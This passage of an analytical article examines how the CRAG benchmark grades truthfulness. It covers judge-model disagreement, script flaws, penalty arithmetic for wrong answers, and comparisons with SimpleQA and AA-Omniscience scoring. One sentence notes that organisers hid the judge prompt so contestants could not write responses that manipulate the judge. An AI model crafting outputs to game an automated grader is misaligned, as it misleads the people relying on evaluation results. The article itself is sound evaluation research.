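- The Llama judge exists only as a placeholder.

The script also loads only the main reference answer, not the alternative answers that the organisers added to the data. Researchers have to repair the script before using it, and two groups may repair it differently. For example, one may include the alternative answers while the other leaves them out.

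### Hard cases

The table compares the human criteria with the script on responses that are hard to classify. The last column assumes a repaired script and a judge that follows its prompt.

| Response | Human graders | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer with a false side detail | acceptable if the detail is minor | usually correct |
| Right but incomplete list | acceptable | incorrect |
| Irrelevant reply | incorrect | incorrect |
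| "It might be 1957", when 1957 is right | no explicit rule | incorrect |
| "I don't know, perhaps 1957", when 1957 is right | no explicit rule | missing |
| Answer that used to be right | incorrect | incorrect |
| Request for clarification | missing | incorrect |
| Empty output after a crash | missing | incorrect |
| False premise explained without the word "invalid" | no explicit rule, probably perfect | incorrect |

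In one of the worked examples in Meta's prompt, a response gets full marks despite a false detail. The question is whether Patricia Place or Lana Clarkson is younger, and the response correctly picks Lana Clarkson but compares her age with that of Patricia Clarkson, a different person. In another example, a response gets 0 because it gives the right answer and then contradicts it.

The judge should accept a list only if it contains exactly the same items as the reference. In one example, a response names two of the four days on which a company paid dividends. The judge marks it 0, meaning incorrect, which scores −1. A human grader could call the same response accurate but incomplete and give it 0.5, a difference of 1.5 points. Extra items also count as errors. A list of the Matrix films that includes all four in the reference but adds *The Animatrix*, a collection of animated shorts from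 the same franchise, is also marked 0.

Rounded numbers are allowed, but the examples do not make clear how much rounding is acceptable. "102 million" is accepted for box-office takings of 101,756,123, while "$2.16 billion" is rejected for a market value of $2,237,578,268, which is about 3% off. "25 years" is also rejected for "24 years and 255 days", although many people would round it that way.

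**Hedged guesses.** The two responses with 1957 in the table contain the same guess and express similar doubt. The judge should reject "It might be 1957" because it is not a definite answer. The other response never reaches the judge because it contains the phrase that the script looks for. This difference in wording changes the score by a full point. Human graders have no rule for such cases and might accept both.

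Neither the grading prompt nor the human criteria distinguish an answer that was once true from one that a model made up. One example in the prompt asks for the last three British prime ministers. The response lists Liz Truss, Boris Johnson and Theresa May, which was right until Rishi Sunak took office in October 2022, and it gets 0. The human criteria also treat an answer about a significantly different period as incorrect.

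Under the human grading criteria, an empty response counts as missing, but garbled text from a crash counts as incorrect because it is unintelligible. The script instead passes an empty response to the judge, which is unlikely to accept it.

The question about when Hamburg became the biggest city in Germany has a false premise. A helpful reply would be that it never did and that Berlin is bigger, but the script counts this as a hallucination because it doesn't contain the word "invalid". "That premise is invalid" would be marked correct, with or without an explanation. The prompt printed in Yang and colleagues' paper is stricter and accepts only the exact phrase "invalid question". The script can also mark a correct answer to an ordinary question as incorrect because it contains "invalid". If a question is about what a court did to a law and the reference answer is "struck it down", the script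 marks "the court invalidated it" as incorrect without consulting the judge model.

CRAG counts a response as a hallucination if the grading procedure neither accepts it as correct nor recognises it as missing, so a hallucination need not contain anything false. The clearest example in the grading prompt is a question about Michael Jordan's age, with the reference answer 61. The response gives his date of birth, 17 February 1963, which is true and enough to work out his age. It gets 0 because it does not state the age, so the script reports it as a hallucination.

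### How well the judges match human grades

Yang and colleagues compared both judges with human grades on the public test set and calculated precision and recall for each class. For correct answers, precision is the share of responses accepted by the judge that people also accepted, and recall is the share of responses accepted by people that the judge also accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The last column shows F1 recalculated from the printed figures.

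| Judge | Class | Precision | Recall | F1 as printed | F1 recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | correct | 98.8 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | incorrect | 86.8 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | correct | 98.5 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | incorrect | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

For missing answers, all the figures are 100% for both judges.

Yang and colleagues report an F1 of 92.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on correct answers, but its precision and recall give 95.4. The 92.0 was probably copied by mistake from the value for incorrect answers. The error also lowers this judge's average F1 in the main text to 94.7%, when it should be about 95.8%.

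GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward rejecting answers, which the averages don't show. It rejected 7.8% of the answers that people had accepted, but accepted only 2.2% of the answers they had rejected. As a result, more than one in eight of the responses it marked incorrect were ones that people had rated acceptable or perfect.

Such errors affect the truthfulness score twice, because an answer that moves from correct to incorrect loses its point and gains a penalty. Suppose people would grade 60% of a system's answers correct, 30% incorrect and 10% missing, for a score of 30. With the error rates above, the score would be 22.0 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 30.8 with Llama 3, for an average of 26.4. If a researcher used only one judge, the choice between them could change the reported score by almost 9 points.

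The validation does not separate perfect from acceptable answers, so it cannot show how much of the gain from merging the two remains in practice. Acceptable answers make up about 16% of the answers that people accepted from Copilot Pro. With this mix, GPT-3.5 Turbo could have rejected up to half of the acceptable answers, and rejecting a quarter of them is enough to erase the gain. Llama 3 rejected so few answers that most of the gain would remain.

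The perfect result for missing answers is weak evidence of how well refusals worded differently from "I don't know" would be graded. Yang and colleagues do not name the systems whose answers they used for the comparison. But in their own experiments, they told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and a program can find that phrase without judgement.

It is also uncertain how far the validation applies to other CRAG results. Yang and colleagues describe their printed prompt only as "similar" to the one they used, and they kept the contest's exact prompt secret so that contestants could not write responses that manipulate the judge. Meta's published script uses a different, much longer prompt with ten rules and more than thirty worked examples. Its default judge, GPT-4, is not one of the two that Yang and colleagues validated.

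### Changing the judge or the prompt

Later researchers have used newer judges. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models each grade the same five systems' answers on CRAG. All five use Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents. One has no further training, and the other four differ in their training. The table gives their truthfulness scores.

| System | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Qwen2.5 72B as judge | Gemma 3 27B as judge |
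|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 37.2 | 35.6 | 39.7 |
| R-Tuning | 15.2 | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| No further training | 5.3 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.4 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | −3.7 | −5.0 | −3.1 |

TruthRL, with a lead of about 20 points, stays ahead under any of the judges, but the order of models with closer scores can depend on the judge. With the Llama judge, the model without further training scores almost 4 points higher than the one with supervised fine-tuning. That lead shrinks to 0.2 points with the Qwen judge, and the order reverses with the Gemma judge.

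The scores and hallucination rates that Wei and colleagues report imply a missing rate of about 24% for TruthRL under each judge. For the other systems, the missing rate varies by no more than 0.2 points between judges. Almost all the disagreement is therefore about whether an answer is correct or incorrect. A change between those two grades counts double in the score, so TruthRL's spread of 4.1 points corresponds to a net change in the grades of only about 2% of the questions.

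Wei and colleagues did not compare these judges with human graders in this test, so it cannot show which of the three scores is closest to what people would give. The results give some reassurance that the Llama judge does not favour the tested systems, which also belong to the Llama family, because its score for TruthRL lies between the other two.

*KERAG* uses only Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to judge its CRAG results, and its main system is built on Llama 3.1 70B. Yang and colleagues used two judges from different companies to try to avoid this overlap. The judge's prompt is similar to CRAG's, but a difference of a few points between a score in *KERAG* and one in the original paper could come from the judge.

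The wording of the judge's prompt can also change grades. In the later CRAG-MM contest, where the reference answers were full sentences, a contestant named Fanyou reported in *Ground Truth (ans_full) and Auto Eavluation* that the published script frequently rejected correct short answers. One question asked when an artist released his first studio album. The reference answer named Chuck Berry, the album *After School Session* and the year 1957, and the judge rejected the response "1957". Fanyou blamed a rule in the prompt under which an answer is incorrect if it lacks essential details. The prompt in Meta's script for the original CRAG should prevent this, because it accepts a concise and correct summary of the reference answer.

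Contestants could not fully check how the official judge would treat such cases. In the CRAG-MM forum thread *Evaluation Method of Leaderboard*, a contestant asked why the published script's scores did not match the leaderboard's. The reply was that the leaderboard used a similar process with different prompts, and that contestants should expect some difference.

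## What the truthfulness formula rewards

Under automatic grading, a system that gets C of N questions right and W wrong has an average grade of (C − W) ÷ N, which is its accuracy minus its hallucination rate. Missing answers score zero but still count in N. A system with 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 missing answers has a truthfulness score of 30 on the scale from −100 to 100 that most papers use.

Because the three rates always add up to 100%, adding 100 to the score and halving the result gives accuracy plus half the missing rate, which in the example is 60 + 5 = 65. Ranking systems by truthfulness is therefore the same as ranking them on an exam with a full mark for a right answer, half a mark for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

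### When answering pays

Suppose a system's answer is right with probability p. Answering has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, while abstaining scores 0. At p = 70%, answering gains 0.4 points on average, and at p = 30% it loses 0.4. The break-even confidence is 50%.

A test designer who considers errors more serious can subtract k points for a wrong answer instead of one. The expected score of answering is then p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k):

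- With k = 1, as in CRAG, the break-even confidence is 1/2, or 50%.
- With k = 3, it is 3/4, or 75%.
- With k = 9, it is 9/10, or 90%. One error cancels nine correct answers, so a system needs more than nine right answers for every wrong one to gain anything.

With k = 0 the score is plain accuracy, the break-even confidence is 0%, and every guess is worth making.

Strictly, p is the probability that the grader will accept the answer, which is not quite the probability that the answer is true. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, rejected good answers more often than it accepted bad ones. If it were the only judge, a system would need to be about 53% sure that people would accept its answer before answering would raise its expected score.

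Human grading gives acceptable answers half a point, which raises the break-even confidence. Some answers can be acceptable at best, for instance because the system has only part of a list. If a is the probability that graders find such an answer acceptable, its expected score is 0.5a − (1 − a), which is positive only if a is above two-thirds. For a typical mix of answers, the effect is small. With Copilot Pro's mix of perfect and acceptable answers, the break-even confidence is 52%.

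Second, half credit can make it sensible to leave out doubtful details. Suppose a system is certain that graders would call a partial answer acceptable, which scores 0.5, but it could also give a full answer that has probability p of being perfect and is otherwise incorrect. The full answer scores 2p − 1 on average, so it is the better choice only if p is above 75%. Under automatic grading, the partial answer scores 1 if the judge model accepts it, which leaves no reason to risk more detail, and −1 if the judge model rejects it.

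### Two behaviours behind one score

ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG scored almost the same in Yang and colleagues' human evaluation. With half a point for each acceptable answer, ChatGPT Plus scored 59.8 + 6.65 − 25.0, or about 41.5, and Meta SG scored 52.5 + 4.85 − 16.0, or about 41.4.

The two assistants behave differently, however. ChatGPT Plus left 1.9% of the questions unanswered and Meta SG 21.8%. Per 1,000 questions, ChatGPT Plus gave 109 more perfect or acceptable answers than Meta SG and 90 more incorrect ones. The extra credit and the extra penalties almost exactly cancel at CRAG's penalty of 1. At other penalties they do not:

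| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | ChatGPT Plus | Meta SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.5 | 57.4 |
| 1 (CRAG) | 50% | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 16.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −8.5 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −158.5 | −86.6 |

The order changes at a penalty of about 1.01. For a user who can easily check an answer, ChatGPT Plus is the more useful of the two. For a user who will act on it without checking, Meta SG is safer, and the tie in the score hides this choice. (The table holds the answers fixed. If the developers had known that the penalty was 9, they would probably have made both systems abstain more often.)

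A truthfulness score alone doesn't show how often a system answers or how accurate its answers are. If M is the missing rate and q is the accuracy when answering, the automatic score is (1 − M)(2q − 1), so many pairs of M and q give the same result. A score of 20 could come from a system that answers every question and is right 60% of the time, or from one that answers a fifth of the questions and is always right. GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval scored 20.0 in Yang and colleagues' tests by answering 47% of the questions and getting 71% of those right.

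Researchers should therefore publish accuracy, hallucination rate and missing rate next to the score, as Yang and colleagues do, so that readers can apply whatever penalty suits their own use. Publishing accuracy when answering (q) and the missing rate (M) is also enough, because accuracy is (1 − M)q and the hallucination rate is (1 − M)(1 − q). Both are needed, because a system can reach 100% accuracy when answering by replying only to the one question it is surest of, and the missing rate doesn't measure errors.

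### Scores for strategies that need little knowledge

A program that replies "I don't know" to every question scores 0. Whether this beats a real system depends partly on the set-up. Llama 3 70B Instruct without retrieval scored 3.4 in Yang and colleagues' experiments. But *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024*, by a team called APEX, reports two baselines that scored below 0: −7.3 for the team's own run of a language model without retrieval and −6.8 for the contest's simple RAG baseline, also with Llama 3 70B.

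Replying "invalid question" to everything scores much worse, at about −76, because it is right for the 525 questions with a false premise (11.9% of the total) and wrong for the other 88.1%.

A system that recognised every false premise and otherwise said "I don't know" would score about 12. It would give users none of the facts they asked for, yet it would score higher than all four results that Yang and colleagues report for Llama 3 70B Instruct, the best of which is 9.1. The system would have to detect false premises very precisely, because sound questions outnumber questions with false premises by more than seven to one. If it caught every false premise but also rejected 13.5% of the sound questions as false premises, the penalties would cancel the gain.

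About 12% of CRAG's questions are comparisons, such as "Who started performing earlier, Adele or Ed Sheeran?" Because the question names both candidates, a random guess is right half the time and has an expected score of 0, the same as abstaining. Any hint that makes one name slightly more likely gives guessing a higher expected score than abstaining. The formula therefore discourages guessing at share prices, where the chance of being right is tiny, but not guessing between two names.

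### Confidence beyond the 50% line

A system gets the best expected score by answering when its confidence is above 50% and abstaining when it is below. The score doesn't depend on whether the system can distinguish 51% confidence from 99%, although a user deciding whether to check the answer would want to know the difference.

A proper scoring rule can test this. It gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

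Take two systems that answer the same 100 questions and are both right on 60. One states a confidence of 60% every time and the other 99%. CRAG gives both a score of 20. Their average Brier scores are:

- **At 60% confidence:** 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.
- **At 99% confidence:** 0.6 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.99)² ≈ 0.392.

A system that always stated 50% would score 0.25. The overconfident system does much worse than that, and the honest one does slightly better. In general, if the true probability is p and the system states r, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The second term is zero only when r equals p.

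CRAG's rule is also proper in a weak sense, because it does not reward a system for acting against its beliefs. But whatever its confidence, the system can only answer or abstain. It cannot report 60% confidence, since the judge's instructions treat "it might be 1957" as an incorrect answer.

The Brier score could not simply replace CRAG's score, because it measures how good the stated probabilities are, not how useful the answers are. A system that answered every question wrongly and always stated 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out the same problem with calibration error, a related measure of how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy.

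All this assumes that a system has some idea of how likely it is to be right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested this with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Answers given with higher confidence were more often right, but the stated confidence was consistently too high. The researchers also put each question to a model 100 times and looked at its most frequent answer. For o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, the frequency of that answer was roughly equal to its chance of being right. How often a model repeats an answer can therefore be a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence, but measuring this takes many more runs.

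Overconfidence lowers a system's score under CRAG's formula. If a system's confidence in its answers is 70% but only 40% are correct, it loses an average of 0.2 points per answer instead of gaining the 0.4 that its confidence implies.

### Reject options and negative marking

The underlying rule predates language models. Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for the practice of penalising errors to control abstention. Chow analysed machines that sort inputs into classes, such as printed characters into letters, and that may refuse an unclear input (the reject option). The best policy is to refuse whenever the probability of the likeliest class falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for a refusal relative to the penalty for an error. In CRAG, a refusal scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores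 2 points less. The penalty for a refusal is therefore half the penalty for an error, which puts Chow's threshold at 50%.

The trade-off in Chow's title arises because raising the threshold turns some errors into refusals, but also some correct classifications. The same machine can therefore have many pairs of error and refusal rates, depending on its threshold. This also applies to a RAG system whose developers can make it more or less cautious, so a single CRAG score describes only one setting.

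The same arithmetic applies to exams that have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE as examples. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so the break-even confidence was 20%, the same as the chance of a blind guess being right. The penalty was meant to make random guessing pointless, but a student who could rule out even one option still did better by guessing. CRAG's penalty is four times as large, and most of its questions have no options to guess from.

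### The argument against accuracy-only grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., September 2025) attributes hallucinations partly to tests that give no points for a wrong answer or a blank. It proves that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Retrieval does not change this, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to produce a clear answer.

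Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their test scores, so a method that replaces wrong guesses with "I don't know" looks useless, or even harmful if it also loses a few lucky guesses. They looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6. They conclude that a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh this incentive to guess, and that the makers of mainstream tests should change their scoring.

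Their proposal is to add a confidence target to each question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the penalty rule above, solved for k. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the confidence target because an unstated penalty forces developers to guess how cautious a model should be. A model tuned for a penalty of 1 will do badly at a penalty of 9, and vice versa, so no single model can be best at both unless it is always right. If the question states the target, one model can adapt to each penalty. Comparing its answers across several targets also shows whether it abstains at the right times, which they call behavioural calibration.

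CRAG, which predates the proposal by more than a year, meets half of it. It penalises errors, and contestants knew the point values, but the questions do not state a confidence target. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the prompts encouraged models to say "I don't know" when their confidence was low, without specifying how low.

In the 2026 version of the argument, published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues called questions with stated scoring "open rubric" and tested the idea on SimpleQA. They gave four models a simple safeguard against hallucination. Each model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. The table gives scores, multiplied by 100, without and with this safeguard.

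| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with penalty 1, scoring not stated | Score with penalty 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score under CRAG's point values, even when the question does not mention the scoring. A penalty for wrong answers is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile. Even without the check, stating the scoring raised the penalised scores by 3 to 20 points. These effects may differ in size on CRAG, where systems have documents to work from, but a CRAG score could plausibly depend on whether a developer put the point values in the prompt.

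The four models remained overconfident when the penalty for wrong answers was higher. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no consistency check, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

Accuracy and CRAG's formula rank two smaller OpenAI models in opposite orders. On SimpleQA, when the models were not told how answers would be scored, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, but CRAG's formula gives it −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

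The later paper also concedes that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that does is less like ordinary use. It adds that a test without stated scoring could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, if the test's designers found suitable penalties for each context. It also acknowledges that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out answers such as "I would guess...", which people use all the time.

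### How SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience score abstention

SimpleQA uses the same three grades as CRAG's automatic procedure, but Wei and colleagues combine them differently. They report the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. With c correct, i incorrect and n unanswered questions, it equals 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

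Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score makes it worthwhile to guess whenever a model is more than 50% sure, but their formula implies an even lower threshold. One more attempt, with probability p of being correct, adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2p to the numerator, so it raises the expected F-score whenever p is more than half the current score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4, so it would have gained from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being correct. This threshold is lower for weaker models, so the F-score encourages them to guess more, whereas CRAG's threshold is the same for every system.

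The two formulas can also rank models differently. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered almost every question and got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0, but the lower score under CRAG's formula, −22.6 to −7.2. All eight models in the original SimpleQA results would have negative scores under CRAG's formula, so a program that never answered would rank first, even though its F-score of 0 would be the lowest.

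Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed penalty avoids the F-score's loophole, but they call the choice of its size somewhat arbitrary. They give the example of a penalty of 9, which would have left none of their models with a score above zero.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), is closer to CRAG. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software, which models answer without tools or documents. The main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions, the same as CRAG's automatic score except that partly correct answers earn 0. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident and a statement that abstaining is better than being wrong, but no confidence threshold.

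| Measure | Correct | Partly correct | No answer | Wrong | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, human grading | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | about 50% |
| CRAG, automatic grading | 1 | 1 or −1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, share correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SimpleQA, F-score | no fixed points | no fixed points | no fixed points | no fixed points | half the F-score |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 50% |

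If acceptable (partly correct) answers earned no credit, ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG would no longer be tied, and Meta SG would lead by 36.5 to 34.8.

AA-Omniscience also defines "hallucination rate" differently, so its rates are not directly comparable with CRAG's. It divides incorrect answers by all answers that are not fully correct, including abstentions, while CRAG divides them by all questions. GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval answered 13.5% of CRAG's questions incorrectly and abstained on 53.0%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 13.5% by CRAG's definition and 13.5 ÷ (13.5 + 53.0), or about 20%, by AA-Omniscience's.

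Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 at the test's launch in November 2025. Only three models scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The researchers add that no tested model came close to abstaining from every question, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of them.

Scores have risen much higher since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It would still score about 43 with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, but about −29 with a penalty of 9. At the higher penalty, even the leading model would score better by answering nothing, unless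 it became more selective about which questions it answered.

Different models have the lowest hallucination rates. Two versions of Gemini 4 lead with 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B with 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B is very small, and its rate is probably low because it declines most of the questions it cannot answer, which a model can do even if it knows very little.

### The dispute over equal weights

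Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that a hallucinated answer can do more harm than a missing one because it ruins users' trust. This explains why a wrong answer should score below 0, but not why it should score −1 rather than −0.5 or −4.

The APEX team, which came second in two of the contest's three tasks, made this objection soon afterwards. Its paper, *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024*, credits CRAG with including hallucinations in its score but says the "settings lack sufficient justification". It adds that replying "I don't know" to every question can yield a satisfactory score.

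The complaint about justification is fair. The complaint about silence is weaker, because a score of 0 is satisfactory only next to poor systems. Any system that is right more often than it is wrong scores higher than silence, and APEX's own system scored 31.7 in Task 3. If a model is wrong more often than it is right, a user without time to check may be better off with no answer, so ranking silence above it is not absurd.

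A penalty of 1 makes the score easy to calculate and explain, and a positive score means more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues chose the same weight for AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues mention that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" with the same values, and they consider a 50% threshold arguably better than the usual 0%.

They also say it isn't appropriate everywhere. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. The harm from a wrong answer also varies across CRAG's questions. A wrong founding date for a band is a nuisance, while a wrong share price could cost somebody money, yet CRAG deducts one point for either.

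How much a missing answer matters also varies. Someone at a desk who gets "I don't know" loses a few seconds and can open a search engine. Someone who asks a voice assistant while driving may have no other way to find out, so a missing answer is a greater loss. But a wrong answer may also be harder to notice while driving, so it is not clear whether the threshold should be lower or higher.

The truthfulness score also gives every question equal weight. When Yang and colleagues instead weighted question types by how often they occur in real use, Meta SG led ChatGPT Plus by almost nine points.

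Several of CRAG's creators later helped write a paper with a more flexible version of the formula. *TruthRL*, by Zhepei Wei and colleagues, defines truthfulness as w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × missing rate − w₃ × hallucination rate. The default weights of 1, 0 and 1 reproduce CRAG's score, but w₂ is meant to depend on "deployment needs". If the other two weights stay at 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + w₂)/2. Setting w₂ to 0.5 gives a threshold of 75%, the same as raising the hallucination penalty to 3 in CRAG's score. A developer who wants the assistant to answer more often can set w₂ to −0.5, which deducts half a point for each abstention and lowers the threshold to 25%.

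## What systems have scored and how far the scores compare

In 2024 Yang and colleagues ran eight language models on the 1,335 public test questions, once without retrieval and once with the material for each of the three tasks. GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval had the highest truthfulness score of the 32 runs, 20.0. It scored lower in all three tasks.

### The 2024 baselines

Retrieval in these runs was deliberately simple. A program pasted the search engine's page extracts into the prompt in their stored order, up to a fixed limit, which was 4,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. For Tasks 2 and 3, Llama 3 8B Instruct first picked out the names and dates in the question. The program then called every mock API that applied to them and added the results, up to another 2,000 tokens. The prompt also included the query time, a warning that the references might not help, and an instruction to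 answer "I don't know" when in doubt. The table gives averages over the two judge models.

| Model | Material | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) | Truthfulness | Accuracy when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | none | 33.5 | 13.5 | 53.0 | 20.0 | 71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Task 1 | 35.9 | 28.2 | 35.9 | 7.7 | 56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Task 2 | 41.3 | 25.1 | 33.6 | 16.2 | 62 |
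| GPT-4 Turbo | Task 3 | 43.6 | 30.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 59 |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 32.3 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 3.4 | 53 |
| Llama 3 70B | Task 1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 4.5 | 53 |
| Llama 3 70B | Task 2 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 56 |
| Llama 3 70B | Task 3 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 9.1 | 56 |

With the Task 3 material, GPT-4 Turbo answered 74% of the questions instead of 47%. Its accuracy rose by 10.1 percentage points and its hallucination rate by 16.6, so on balance only 38% of the additional answers were correct, well below the 50% needed to keep the truthfulness score from falling.

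Yang and colleagues attribute the additional errors to irrelevant search results. Without documents, GPT-4 Turbo followed the advice to abstain on more than half the questions. With documents, the prompt usually contains names, dates and numbers that look like an answer, even if they belong to a different film or year. The researchers did not test this explanation by removing the irrelevant text, but the differences between the tasks fit it. The web extracts in Task 1 raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 points and the share of incorrect answers by 14.7 points. Adding the short, precise database results in Task 2 raised the correct share by another 5.4 points and lowered the incorrect share by 3.1 points.

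Later work also found that retrieving more text can raise recall without raising truthfulness or accuracy. *PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B with between 0 and 50 of CRAG's web pages. Going from 5 pages to 50 raised recall by about 25%, but the truthfulness score stopped improving after ten pages. *Providing Factual Information with Dual Neural Knowledge* (Dong, 2025), a talk by one of CRAG's makers, compared three kinds of source. Moving from database entries to whole Wikipedia pages raised recall from 95.2% to 99.0% but lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 84.5%.

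Adding the Task 1 web pages raised both accuracy and the hallucination rate for all eight models, and only Llama 3 70B scored higher with the pages than without retrieval. It may have gained because it was less selective about which questions it answered from memory. Only 53% of those answers were right, so that share had less room to fall. Without retrieval, the small model FLAN-T5-XXL left 82% of the questions unanswered and scored 0.7. With the pages, its accuracy almost tripled, from 9.4% to 27.5%, but its hallucination rate quadrupled and its score fell to −9.0.

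Whether retrieval helped GPT-4 Turbo therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Task 3's retrieval raises the model's score if the penalty is below about 0.6 points, but lowers it at CRAG's penalty of 1. Some researchers use CRAG's questions without any penalty. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025), a study of fairness in RAG, for example, reports only the share of correct answers. By that measure, GPT-4 Turbo gains 10.1 points from Task 3's retrieval instead of losing 6.6.

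Yang and colleagues write that scores are higher in Task 3 than in Task 2, and credit better search ranking and recall, but their tables show higher scores for only two of the eight models. Llama 3 70B rose from 8.3 to 9.1 and Mixtral gained 0.6 points, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 16.2 to 13.4 and Llama 3 8B lost 7.2 points. For the two strongest models, the larger set of pages raised both accuracy and the hallucination rate, and GPT-4 Turbo's hallucination rate rose by more than its accuracy.

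For over 30% of the questions, the answer was in the stored web results but did not fit into the prompt used in the simple set-up. The baselines are a starting point for better systems and do not show the best GPT-4 Turbo could have done with this material.

### Five commercial assistants

The commercial assistants that Yang and colleagues tested did much better. Their truthfulness scores ranged from 34.9 to 50.6, but they answered 16% to 25% of the questions incorrectly.

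| System | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) | Score, questions weighted equally | Score, traffic weights | Response time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 17.9 | 7.8 | 50.6 | 60.5 | 11.6 |
| Gemini Advanced | 16.6 | 12.5 | 49.3 | 59.3 | 5.2 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 25.0 | 1.9 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 6.2 |
| Meta SG | 16.0 | 21.8 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 3.4 |
| Perplexity.ai | 25.3 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 4.6 |

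According to the paper's abstract, the best industry systems answer only 63% of questions "without any hallucination". This figure is Copilot Pro's rate of perfect answers, 62.6%. Only about half of the other 37% were hallucinations. Graders marked 17.9% of Copilot Pro's answers incorrect, 7.8% missing, and 11.7% acceptable, which can mean merely incomplete. Copilot Pro was also the best of the five systems, and Meta SG's rate of perfect answers was 52.5%.

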